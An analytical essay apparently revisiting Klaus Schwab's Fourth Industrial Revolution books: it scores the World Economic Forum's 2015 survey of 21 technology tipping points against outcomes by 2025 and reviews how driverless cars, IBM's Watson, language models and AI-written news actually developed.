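In his discussion of economic growth, Schwab calls himself a "pragmatic optimist", between economists who think computers have already made their main contribution and others who expect a surge in growth. He bases his optimism on organisations that have yet to adapt, two billion people whose unmet needs could add to demand, and cleaner technologies that are becoming profitable without heavy subsidy. He expects great benefits and big challenges "in equal measure", and he worries most about inequality.

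Schwab is less consistent about how much of this people can control. In his introduction he writes that technology is not an outside force "over which we have no control". Five pages later he says that innovation is about to bring momentous change throughout the world, "inevitably so". He tells companies to ask when disruption will reach them, not whether it will.

The two statements are compatible if the technologies are certain to arrive and only the terms on which they arrive are open. Schwab seems to mean something like this when he says that inevitable disruption does not leave us "powerless", because we can still settle on common values and make policy accordingly. He also rejects the choice between accepting technology and living without it. That is sensible for technology in general, but it overlooks the possibility of refusing a particular technology.

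Schwab's treatment of gene editing shows the problem. He writes that society is unprepared for the latest genetic techniques "even though they are coming", just after saying that the limits on gene editing are now less technical than "legal, regulatory and ethical". If laws hold a technology back, lawmakers can keep holding it back, so its arrival is not inevitable.

### The 2018 sequel and its proposals for governing technology

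Schwab and Davis tried to resolve the tension in *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, which the Forum released in January 2018 with contributions from more than 200 experts. The book replaces the three clusters with twelve sets of technologies, grouped by whether they extend digital technology, reform the physical world, alter the human being or integrate the environment. Artificial intelligence now shares a chapter with robotics in the group on the physical world.

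The World Economic Forum book argues that human values enter a technology through decisions about investment, design and use. An app designed to maximise viewing time, for instance, carries that priority to everyone who uses it. The book rejects both the idea that technologies are "mere tools" and the idea that they are external forces nobody can guide. This position is better than the one in the 2016 book because it identifies where people can intervene.

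Schwab and Davis also describe the fourth industrial revolution more cautiously, as a "mental model" and a way to frame public conversations. This description is easier to defend, because a mental model can be judged by its usefulness rather than its historical accuracy. But they still make the historical claim, ranking the change with the first three revolutions.

They set three tasks: to share the benefits fairly, to contain harm to third parties and nature, and to ensure that technologies empower people rather than determine their lives. They want developing countries, environmental organisations and ordinary citizens to have a larger part in the discussion. According to the World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade* (2018), leaders should practise "systems leadership", which means developing rules, norms and infrastructure alongside a technology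 instead of afterwards.

Schwab's main proposal for governments is "agile governance", which he had already introduced in 2015 and compared to agile software development (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2016). Under this approach officials keep revising rules together with companies and civil society, whereas under the older one they study an issue at length and then write a rule from the top down. Schwab thought governments should blend two legal principles, one that allows whatever the law does not forbid and one that forbids whatever it does not allow. The Forum opened a Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco to work on such methods, and planned affiliated centres in other countries.

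Schwab argued that agile governance was urgent because the world had taken more than a decade to agree on a collective response to climate change, and a similar delay with the new technologies would forfeit the chance to influence them. A weakness of his proposal is that it addresses how to make rules but not what they should require. Working closely with companies gives regulators knowledge they would otherwise lack, but it also lets the companies help write their own rules. Schwab seemed comfortable with this. In 2016 he had suggested that the private sector and other non-state groups might have to take the lead where governments lag behind on dangerous new technologies.

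### From the fourth industrial revolution to the Intelligent Age

In February 2024 Schwab told a government summit in Dubai that the technologies of the fourth industrial revolution were carrying humankind into an "Intelligent Age", according to The Sociable (2024), a news site critical of the World Economic Forum. That September, in the Forum's *The Intelligent Age* (2024), he announced "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age" as the theme of the January 2025 Davos meeting. He wrote that the world was in a societal revolution, not just "an industrial shift". He also said that he had coined the term "fourth industrial revolution" in 2016, although his own book traced the German name "Industry 4.0" to the Hannover Fair of 2011.

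The drivers changed along with the name. The essay lists artificial intelligence, quantum computing and blockchain, all forms of computing, as the drivers of the new age. Biology, one of the scheme's three domains in 2016, appears mainly as something AI can help with, such as planning treatment from a patient's genes. In an essay for Time, Schwab described AI as a general purpose technology like electricity and the steam engine. That is much closer to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's view, in which one technology spreads everywhere, than to a fusion of three domains.

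In February 2025, Schwab said that the transition to the Intelligent Age was exponential, whereas those of the agricultural and industrial ages had been linear, according to The Sociable's *Klaus Schwab is writing a book on the 'Intelligent Age'*. Nine years earlier, he had used the same contrast to separate the fourth industrial revolution from the first three. If the industrial age includes the fourth revolution, his later claim implies that this revolution was linear too.

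## The World Economic Forum's 21 forecasts for 2025

Schwab took the 21 forecasts for 2025 in his 2016 book from a survey by one of the Forum's expert panels, the Global Agenda Council on the Future of Software and Society. He gave the percentage of respondents who expected each event by then.

The council published the survey as the World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015). Erik Brynjolfsson was the council's vice-chair, and its chair, Victoria Espinel, used his description of the second machine age in her preface. The forecasts are therefore somewhat connected to both narratives, although only Schwab included them in a book.

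### What the survey asked

In March 2015 the council asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when they thought each event would happen, and received 816 responses. Respondents could choose a range of dates, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answer "never".

The council called the events tipping points, meaning moments when technologies reach mainstream society. That description fits 13 of them, such as 90 per cent of the population using smartphones. The other eight are first instances, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver, and can happen without the technology becoming mainstream.

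For each event, *Deep Shift* reports the share of respondents who answered "10 years" or less, which is the percentage Schwab reprinted, and an average expected year, which excludes everyone who answered "never". For example, 45 per cent expected an artificial intelligence on a company's board of directors by 2025, 30.5 per cent said never, and the remaining quarter or so gave a later date, so the average year of 2026 excludes nearly a third of the respondents.

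The share measures how many respondents expected an event by 2025, but not how sure they were. Suppose all 816 had thought an event 55 per cent likely by then. Asked for a date, each could reasonably have picked one within ten years, and the published share would have been 100 per cent. Had they all thought it 45 per cent likely, the share could have been zero. The futurist Andy Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, separates predictions, which are yes-or-no statements with a date, from forecasts, which attach a probability. In his terms, the council collected predictions, and the percentages made them look like forecasts.

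The Forum's own press release, *Robots in the Boardroom and Other Technology Tipping Points* (2015), encouraged the mistake by describing the survey as showing "how likely any given technology is to reach its tipping point". It also gave the share for a robotic pharmacist as 75 per cent, but the full report gives 86.5. Schwab went further and wrote that the events "are all expected to occur in the next 10 years", although fewer than half the respondents expected the AI director by then and the average date for four of the events was 2026 or 2027. By the Davos meeting in January 2016, the Malaysian newspaper The Star had reported in *Here come the robots* (2016) that implantable phones and connected reading glasses would become "scientific fact by 2025".

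Brechbuhl (2015), a council member from the Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth College, had described the report more modestly, as a start at raising awareness.

### Who answered

All the respondents came from the technology sector. *Deep Shift* gives no response rate or breakdown by country or occupation, so it is hard to say how well they represented even that sector. They were well placed to judge how fast software would improve, but many of the events depended on transplant surgeons, census statisticians, auditors, tax officials and city traffic engineers. Some respondents also stood to gain if the events happened, as did some of the executives Schwab consulted for his book.

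The choice of questions probably mattered as much. Espinel ran BSA, the software industry's trade association, and the council included executives from General Electric and Siemens as well as academics and a European Commission adviser. All 21 events are successes for some technology. The council did not ask about products that companies might withdraw or trends that might stall, so a sceptic could only answer "never" or choose a distant date. On driverless cars, 1 per cent answered "never". The council also left out software that writes prose and computer code, which hundreds of millions of people were using by 2025.

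Another complaint, from the futurist Steve Sammartino in *Why predicting the future is more about sociology than technology*, was that the results concentrated on what technology could do and neglected people's social and economic incentives. The outcomes give this complaint considerable support.

### How the forecasts turned out

In the table, "first" marks a first instance and "mass" a threshold of widespread use. An event counts as too vague if two reasonable readings of its wording give different answers. The deadline is the end of December 2025, nine months beyond the ten years the respondents had in mind.

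| Tipping point | Kind | Expected it by 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | Mass | 91.2% | Not met: smartwatches are common, connected garments are rare |
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage, funded by advertising | Mass | 91.0% | Not met: only 74% were online |
| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | Mass | 89.2% | Not met: about 20 billion connected devices |
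| First robotic pharmacist in the US | First | 86.5% | Too vague: hospital robots already dispensed pills |
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | Mass | 85.5% | Not met: sales in the millions, wearers in the billions |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | Mass | 84.4% | Not met: 74% online |
| First 3D-printed car in production | First | 84.1% | Too vague: carmakers print parts, not whole cars |
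| First government replaces its census with big data | First | 82.9% | Too vague: some had already switched to official registers |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | First | 81.7% | Not met |
| 5% of consumer products printed in 3D | Mass | 81.1% | Not met: well under 1% |
| 90% of the population use smartphones | Mass | 80.7% | Not met: about 59% |
| 90% of the population have regular internet access | Mass | 78.8% | Not met: 74% |
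| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | Mass | 78.2% | Not met: a few thousand cars |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | First | 76.4% | Not met |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | Mass | 75.4% | Too vague: auditors use AI but still sign the audits |
| First tax collected through a blockchain | First | 73.1% | Met: Ohio, 2018 |
| Over half of home internet traffic is for appliances | Mass | 69.9% | Not met: most traffic is video |
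| More trips by car sharing than in private cars, worldwide | Mass | 67.2% | Not met |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | First | 63.7% | Too vague: Bhutan's capital already had none |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | Mass | 57.9% | Not met: about 2.5% |
| First AI on a corporate board | First | 45.2% | Too vague: a Hong Kong firm claimed one in 2014 |

One event clearly happened, fourteen did not, and six are too vague to score.

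### Near and distant misses

Among the forecasts of mass use, the two about getting people online came closest. When the council wrote its report, 43 per cent of the world's population was online. The share was 74 per cent in 2025 and 76 per cent in 2026, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency (ITU, 2026). By 2025 it had therefore risen by 31 of the 47 percentage points needed to reach 90 per cent. *Deep Shift* also predicted that three-quarters of the world would be online "in only a few years", which took about a decade. The share is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income countries.

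The forecast about digital presence had a lower threshold, 80 per cent. If digital presence means people's own activity online, the forecast fell only six points short on the same figures. Counting mobile phone owners instead gives a lower share. ITU estimates that 84 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, but about one person in six is under ten, so owners are only about 70 per cent of the whole population.

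That age structure makes the smartphone forecast look careless. Even if everyone aged ten or over had a smartphone, the share of the world's population with one would be about 84 per cent, short of the 90 per cent that four-fifths of the respondents expected. *Deep Shift* switches between "the population" and "the adult population", and respondents may have done the same.

The closest worldwide measure is the number of people who use mobile internet on their own device, nearly always a phone. The GSMA (2026), the trade association for mobile operators, counted 4.8 billion of them at the end of 2025, about 59 per cent of the world's population. North America had the highest share of any region in 2024, at only 81 per cent, according to the GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). *Deep Shift* also included a much more cautious outside forecast that smartphones would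 reach 59 per cent of the population by 2019, which came true about six years late.

Progress was slow largely because many people who had mobile broadband coverage did not use it. The council had expected the main difficulties to be extending coverage and making access affordable, and it described internet drones, balloons and satellites as ways to reach people. Facebook gave up building its drones in 2018 and Google's parent company closed the balloon project in 2021, but ordinary mobile networks reached nearly everyone anyway. According to GSMA, the share of people living outside mobile broadband coverage fell from 19 per cent in 2015 to 4 per cent in 2024, while the share who had coverage but did not use it fell from about half to 38 per cent.

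For these people the main obstacle is the price of a handset, followed by a lack of digital skills. GSMA estimates that an entry-level device costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 per cent of a month's income, and 76 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Demand from AI data centres has made memory chips more expensive, which has raised the price of cheap phones. About 160 million people started using mobile internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million the year before. In low- and middle-income countries, 73 per cent of men and 64 per cent of women own a smartphone, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*. Because the technology itself worked, a survey of technology executives was unlikely to pick up these problems.

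The move towards free storage reversed. Respondents expected free storage to arrive before any of the other changes, in 2018 on average, and 91 per cent expected it by 2025. The reasoning was that the price of storage had been falling tenfold every five years, so companies would soon give it away. Google Photos offered unlimited free storage for compressed pictures from 2015, but ended the offer for new uploads in June 2021. Cheap storage had encouraged people to keep more, and the companies found they could charge for it.

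Most of the other forecasts of mass use missed by far more. Uber, the best-known ride service, handles more than 30 million trips a day worldwide, including meal deliveries, while Americans alone make several hundred million car journeys a day.

The blockchain forecast is harder to assess because it refers to storing a share of world GDP, which is a year's output and cannot be stored. *Deep Shift* compared the total value of bitcoin, which it put at $20 billion, with a world GDP of about $80 trillion, which gave 0.025 per cent. On the same basis, all cryptocurrencies together were worth about $3 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly 2.5 per cent of a GDP of some $117 trillion. The share had risen a hundredfold in ten years, but the forecast required a four-hundredfold rise.

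### Firsts that had already happened

Four of the eight "first" events had some claim to have happened before anyone filled in the survey.

Robots were working in American pharmacies long before 2015. In 2011 the University of California, San Francisco opened a hospital pharmacy where machines picked, packaged and labelled pills, and it reported 350,000 doses without an error. The forecast was already out of date when the council wrote it if "robotic pharmacist" means a machine that dispenses medicine, but no American state has one that checks prescriptions, advises patients and holds a licence. *Deep Shift* does little to clarify which meaning was intended, since it illustrates the forecast with Baxter, a factory robot that had nothing to do with pharmacies.

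Whether the forecast of an AI company director came true also depends on what counts as a director. In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. VITAL analysed data on biotechnology companies, and the directors agreed to consult it before investing. The firm later explained that the board had treated VITAL as an observer with a say because the law did not recognise a program as a director. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and announced that an AI system had a vote on its board. If that counts as a real directorship, the forecast was met before the end of 2025. But a board can call almost anything a member, and most company law still makes humans responsible for the decisions.

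Whether the census forecast came true depends on what "big data" means. Denmark held a census in 1981 without sending out forms, by combining official registers of people, homes and jobs, and several other countries followed. Those registers are large, but "big data" more often means mobile phone records or web searches, and no government has replaced its census with those. Britain's statisticians spent years considering whether official records could replace the census in England and Wales, and in June 2025 they recommended another census in 2031.

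The council forecast a city without traffic lights, meaning one where connected cars and sensors had made the lights unnecessary. No such city exists. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, fits the wording because it has around 100,000 people and no traffic lights, but police officers direct its traffic by hand.

These cases show a flaw in the survey. People could answer "it has already happened", and the published share covers every answer of ten years or less. A respondent who knew about the hospital robots in San Francisco would therefore apparently have been counted in the same total as one who expected the first robot in 2024.

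The one forecast that clearly came true, though on a small scale, was that a government would collect tax via a blockchain for the first time. In November 2018 Ohio began letting businesses pay state taxes in bitcoin. The payments travelled over a blockchain, although a private processor converted them to dollars before they reached the state. Only a handful of businesses used the service, and Ohio shut it down in 2019.

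### First instances, mass use and confidence

Forecasts of a first instance did better than forecasts of mass use. Of the eight forecasts of a first instance, one came true, two did not, and five were too vague to score. None of the thirteen forecasts of mass use came true. Counting every vague case as correct gives six out of eight for first instances and one out of thirteen for mass use, but four of those six had arguably happened by 2015, so they show little foresight.

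The difference is unsurprising, because a first needs one company or government willing to try something, perhaps for the publicity, while mass use needs hundreds of millions of people to want a thing and be able to afford it. On average, though, more respondents expected each mass-use event by 2025 (79 per cent) than each first (74 per cent).

The forecasts with more support were no more accurate. Of the eleven events that more than 80 per cent of respondents expected, eight did not happen and three are too vague to judge. Of the ten with less support, one happened, six did not and three are too vague. The two forecasts with the most support, connected clothes and free storage, both failed outright, while the AI director, which had the least, is one of the likelier to have come true. One clear success among 21 is too few to conclude that agreement among experts is a bad sign.

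The percentages perform badly if they are read as probabilities, as the press release invited people to do. They imply that about twelve of the fifteen events with a clear outcome should have happened. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the blockchain tax the gap is 1 − 0.731, which squares to 0.07, and for the connected clothes it is 0.912, which squares to 0.83. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and somebody who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The survey's percentages score about 0.60.

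## Driverless cars and Watson: the AI examples

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard published *The New Division of Labor*, a book about which work computers would take over and which they would leave to people. They ranked tasks by how fully people could write down the rules for them. Arithmetic was at one end, along with tasks such as checking a mortgage application against a lender's criteria. At the other end were tasks that people do by recognising patterns, usually without being able to explain how. Their example was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic, and they found it hard to imagine anyone working out rules that would reproduce what the driver does. They also expected people to keep work that depends on complex conversation, such as teaching, managing and selling.

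They reasoned that a programmer who can't state the rules for a task can't automate it, because computers follow rules. But any procedure that gets the right result will do, even if it isn't the one people use. A machine can measure with lasers what a driver judges by eye, or learn from thousands of examples a pattern that nobody has described.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the division was reasonable in 2004 but argued that it was out of date within a few years. In their view, Google's driverless car had mastered a task that depends on recognising patterns, and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, had begun to handle complex communication.

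### The ride on Highway 101

When Levy and Murnane's book came out, the evidence supported them. In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 150 miles of the Mojave Desert. Nobody won, and the best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered 7.4 miles, about 5 per cent of the course, before it got stuck on an embankment. Five vehicles finished a similar race the following year. Google later hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team, and in 2010 it announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human control.

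Brynjolfsson and McAfee rode in one of these cars on Highway 101 in Silicon Valley in the summer of 2012, with two Google employees in the front seats ready to take over. They were nervous when the car began driving itself, but it drove carefully and obeyed the rules, and they soon found the ride dull. When the traffic ahead stopped, the car braked smoothly to a halt. A spinning laser scanner on the roof took more than a million measurements of the surroundings each second, and software compared them with a detailed map that Google had made beforehand. Humans don't drive this way, which is why Levy and Murnane had gone wrong by looking for the rules that human drivers follow.

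However, the ride didn't fully test their argument, because a freeway has hardly any pedestrians and no oncoming traffic to turn across, unlike the ordinary streets where Levy and Murnane's left turn takes place. It took another eight years before the Google project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a service to the public with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars now routinely make such turns, so Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right that a machine could do it.

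### One car in ten

Schwab went further. After mentioning Google's 2010 announcement, he wrote that driverless cars "could soon become a widespread reality on the road". In the World Economic Forum's 2015 survey, about 79 per cent of respondents expected driverless cars to make up 10 per cent of all cars on US roads by 2025, and the average expected date was 2026.

The United States has about 290 million cars and light trucks, so the forecast implied about 29 million driverless ones. Americans buy around 16 million new vehicles a year, and the average vehicle on the road is nearly 13 years old. If driverless cars had gone on sale when Waymo opened its service in late 2020, they would have had to make up nearly two-fifths of all new vehicles sold from 2021 to 2025, a calculation the respondents could mostly have done in 2015.

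| | Driverless vehicles | Share of US cars |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2025 | 29,000,000 | 10% |
| Waymo, December 2025 | just over 3,000 | 0.001% |
| Waymo, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 0.0014% |
| Waymo's plan for the end of 2027 | 20,000 | 0.007% |

The December figure comes from Oh, in *Waymos now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, and the two later ones from Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Adding Waymo's American rivals would barely change the table. Earlier in 2026 Tesla's robotaxi service ran only in Austin, with a person on board as a backstop in most of its cars, and Amazon's Zoox was still running pilots in Las Vegas and San Francisco, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Many more Teslas steer themselves while a driver supervises, but Tesla had built only about nine million cars worldwide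 by the end of 2025, so the forecast would still be wrong even if every one of them counted.

If Waymo carries out its plan and then doubles its fleet every year, the fleet would reach 29 million in 2038, after about ten and a half more doublings.

The number of rides gives a better impression of scale than the number of vehicles, because a taxi is in use all day. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 by February 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and to half a million soon after. Half a million rides a week is about 18 a day for each of its 4,000 cars, but still only one in several thousand of the car journeys Americans make.

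The service is also heavily concentrated in three cities. Waymo operated in 15 cities in November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). But Bloomberg's estimates, reported in September (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), put more than 1,200 of the cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, or about two-thirds of the fleet. Houston and Orlando had little more than 50 each.

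Some of the expected benefits look doubtful too. The Forum's report suggested that driverless cars could reduce congestion and emissions. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that its cars drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger. A private car always carries at least its driver. Empty cars take up as much road as full ones, though Waymo's cars are electric, which helps with emissions.

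### What slowed the spread

One cause was rare situations. Highways are mostly predictable, which made the 2012 ride possible, but a driverless car also has to cope when workers have moved the lanes. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists freeway rides in just five of the company's 13 operating areas. Waymo stopped the rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled 3,871 vehicles to correct the software, and resumed the rides in late July.

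On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, the same highway where Brynjolfsson and McAfee had taken their ride. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an imminent hazard and suspended it from 11 November until Waymo can show that its cars respond properly to such situations, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt on US 101 and paused freeway rides everywhere. In 2015 the Forum's council had listed a ban on human drivers on freeways as a possible drawback of driverless cars.

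Proving safety takes a long time as well, because human drivers seldom kill anyone. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than people. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If *r* is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is:

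(1 − *r*)^*n*

At the human death rate, the chance of driving without a death falls to 5 per cent after about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. According to Oh, Waymo had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025.

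Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared sooner. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about average safety, though the company produced it. It does not resolve the concern about the construction zones, where one flaw can affect every car running the same software.

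Accidents also drove two of the main competitors out of the business. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, ran over a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permit, saying the company had not been open about what happened. Cruise took its fleet off the streets (Fortune 2024), and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

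The remaining obstacles are more ordinary. Waymo has to test its cars in each new city, find somewhere to charge and clean them, and pay for them. It borrowed $5 billion in October 2026, partly to enlarge its fleet, according to Dimauro. It had aimed earlier that year for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in November it claimed only "more than half a million".

### Watson in the quiz and in the hospital

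IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues are full of puns and allusions. In February 2011, over two games shown on three evenings, Watson won $77,147 against $24,000 for Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, the show's biggest money winner. *Building Watson* (2010), by project leader David Ferrucci and his colleagues, reports that the system the team started from got 13 per cent of clues right when it attempted them all. Winning human contestants usually attempted 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right.

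Watson first analysed a clue to decide what kind of thing the answer should be. It then searched some 200 million pages of stored text for candidates, and more than a hundred small programs scored the evidence for each. A statistical model trained on old clues turned the scores into a confidence level, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if the level was high enough. In one final round, where every player must answer, the category was US cities and Watson said Toronto. It had bet only $947 because its confidence was low.

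Watson's win was good evidence that computers could handle untidy language, but weaker evidence that they could hold a conversation. Levy and Murnane had been thinking of teachers and managers, who have to notice that someone has misunderstood and try again, whereas Watson only had to give one short answer to each clue.

Medicine looked like the natural next step for Watson because no doctor can read everything. An article quoted in the World Economic Forum's report estimated that keeping up with new medical data would take 160 of the 168 hours in a week. Brynjolfsson and McAfee described Watson's training in medicine and expected it to support doctors' judgement, not replace it. Schwab wrote that Watson could already help recommend treatments for cancer patients within minutes by comparing their records and genes with nearly all current medical knowledge.

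The article in the Forum's report also credited Watson with 90 per cent accuracy in diagnosing lung cancer "in some tests", against 50 per cent for humans. An executive at the health insurer WellPoint had given journalists the same figures in 2013 without pointing to a published trial. IBM's main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, suggested treatments for patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

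Watson's results in cancer care were poor. University of Texas auditors found that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before using it to treat patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents listing unsafe and incorrect recommendations from Watson for Oncology. In one test case, the product suggested a drug that can cause severe haemorrhage for a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding. Doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it largely on a small number of invented patients, so its advice reflected the preferences of a few specialists more than the world's medical literature. Some hospitals found that its advice usually matched their own doctors' decisions, but this agreement doesn't show that patients do better.

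IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health data companies. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

Watson's performance on *Jeopardy!* had misled people about how close it was to being useful in medicine. About 95 per cent of the quiz's answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and each clue has one correct response that a judge can check at once. A cancer patient's notes may be incomplete, the studies may conflict, and good doctors may disagree about treatment. IBM also had hundreds of thousands of old quiz clues to train Watson on, but nothing comparable in oncology.

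### Diagnosis and conversation in 2026

Computers have since become very good at diagnosis using a different method. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next, and further training teaches them to answer questions. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is built on such models. In the version Microsoft described in 2025, a model played a panel of doctors with different duties, such as keeping a list of possible diagnoses or arguing against the leading one.

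Microsoft AI tested MAI-DxO and generalist physicians on simulated cases in a study published in *Science* in October 2026 and summarised in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Both started with little information and had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

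The emergency cases matter more for the books' claims, because a journal chooses its cases partly for being baffling, and few generalists would expect to solve them alone. The gap on ordinary cases was still 33 percentage points. The study could not measure what Watson failed to do, which was to work with real records and frightened patients and help those patients recover more often. Schwab's description of a machine that compares one patient's history with most of medical knowledge was wrong about the product he named, but it fairly describes what language models can now do.

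People have started asking AI about their health without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. In an American Medical Association survey, 66 per cent of American physicians said they had used AI in their work in 2024, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, though much of that use was for paperwork.

Language models also held conversations, which Watson had not done. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, tested this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, participants chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time. A five-minute chat is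 a weak test of the ability to teach or manage, but Levy and Murnane had thought even this kind of exchange with a computer was a long way off.

This counts against Levy and Murnane, but also against part of *The Second Machine Age*. After arguing that the old boundary had fallen, Brynjolfsson and McAfee drew a new one in their advice to workers. Two of the three abilities they assigned to humans, complex communication and recognising patterns in the broadest sense, were on Levy and Murnane's list. They had extrapolated boldly about cars and quizzes, but they assumed the new boundary would hold for some time, and it held for less than a decade.

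### Ninety per cent of the news

Schwab expected writing to be one of the safer occupations, though perhaps not for long. He repeated a forecast by Kristian Hammond, a co-founder of Narrative Science, that algorithms could be generating 90 per cent of news by the mid-2020s, most of it without human intervention. Hammond's company sold software that turned data into prose, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast. In 2012 he had told *Wired* that the share would pass 90 per cent within 15 years, or by 2027.

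Such software filled in templates, which suited stories that are mostly numbers. The Associated Press began automating company earnings reports in 2014 and went from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000. Templates could never have written most news, which isn't mainly numbers, but language models can write any kind of story if given the facts.

The best measurement for newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), by Jenna Russell and colleagues. They took 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American papers had published online in the summer of 2025 and ran them through a program that detects machine-written text. It marked about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated, a tenth of the share Hammond had forecast. Graphite, a marketing firm, applied a different detector to 65,000 English-language web articles and judged that AI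 had written about half of those published in late 2024, after which the share levelled off. Many of these were advertising and advice pages, which few people would call news.

Detectors make mistakes, but not enough to explain the gap between 9 per cent and 90. Schwab wrote only that algorithms "could" generate 90 per cent, and by 2025 they probably could have. But editors still want a person to telephone sources and take responsibility for errors.

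### Capability, method and spread

Both books were right that machines would drive in traffic, answer hard questions in ordinary language and help to diagnose illness. Many experts doubted this in 2004, and some still did when *The Second Machine Age* appeared. The books' examples were poor guides to the methods that would succeed. Watson's combination of text search and scoring programs had almost no commercial success, and Google's 2012 car depended heavily on prepared maps and hand-written software. The technique that later mattered most was training large neural networks, programs that adjust millions or billions of internal numbers as they process examples. Brynjolfsson came to emphasise learning from examples in his 2016 lecture on the "second wave", two years after the book.

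It was even harder to foresee how fast each technology would spread. Schwab thought that driverless cars could soon be widespread and that talking to computers would soon be the norm. His second prediction came much closer. Driverless cars looked nearly finished in 2012, but there were only thousands of them in 2026. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Two differences explain much of this gap. ChatGPT runs on phones and computers that people already own, while each additional robotaxi is another vehicle to buy. A driving error can also kill someone, while a wrong answer in a chat usually wastes a few minutes of the user's time.

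Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave half of this explanation in their book. They argued that digital goods spread quickly because copies cost almost nothing, which should have made them more cautious about driverless cars than about programs that only produce words.

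## Baxter and the industrial robot

Robot arms, like driverless taxis, spread slowly because somebody has to build, install and maintain every one. Both books still presented the same robot, Baxter, as a sign of what was coming. Baxter had two arms, no legs, and a screen with cartoon eyes. Rethink Robotics, a Boston company that Rodney Brooks had co-founded in 2008, launched it in 2012. Brooks had run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

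Brynjolfsson and McAfee use a jelly factory to explain what Brooks was trying to do. Machines on the line squirt the right amount of jelly into each jar, screw on the lid and stick on the label, but a person puts the empty jars on the conveyor belt. The jars arrive twelve to a cardboard box and shift about inside it. A person can see where each jar is and pick it up, but a conventional robot repeats a fixed movement, so it misses a jar that is two centimetres out of place.

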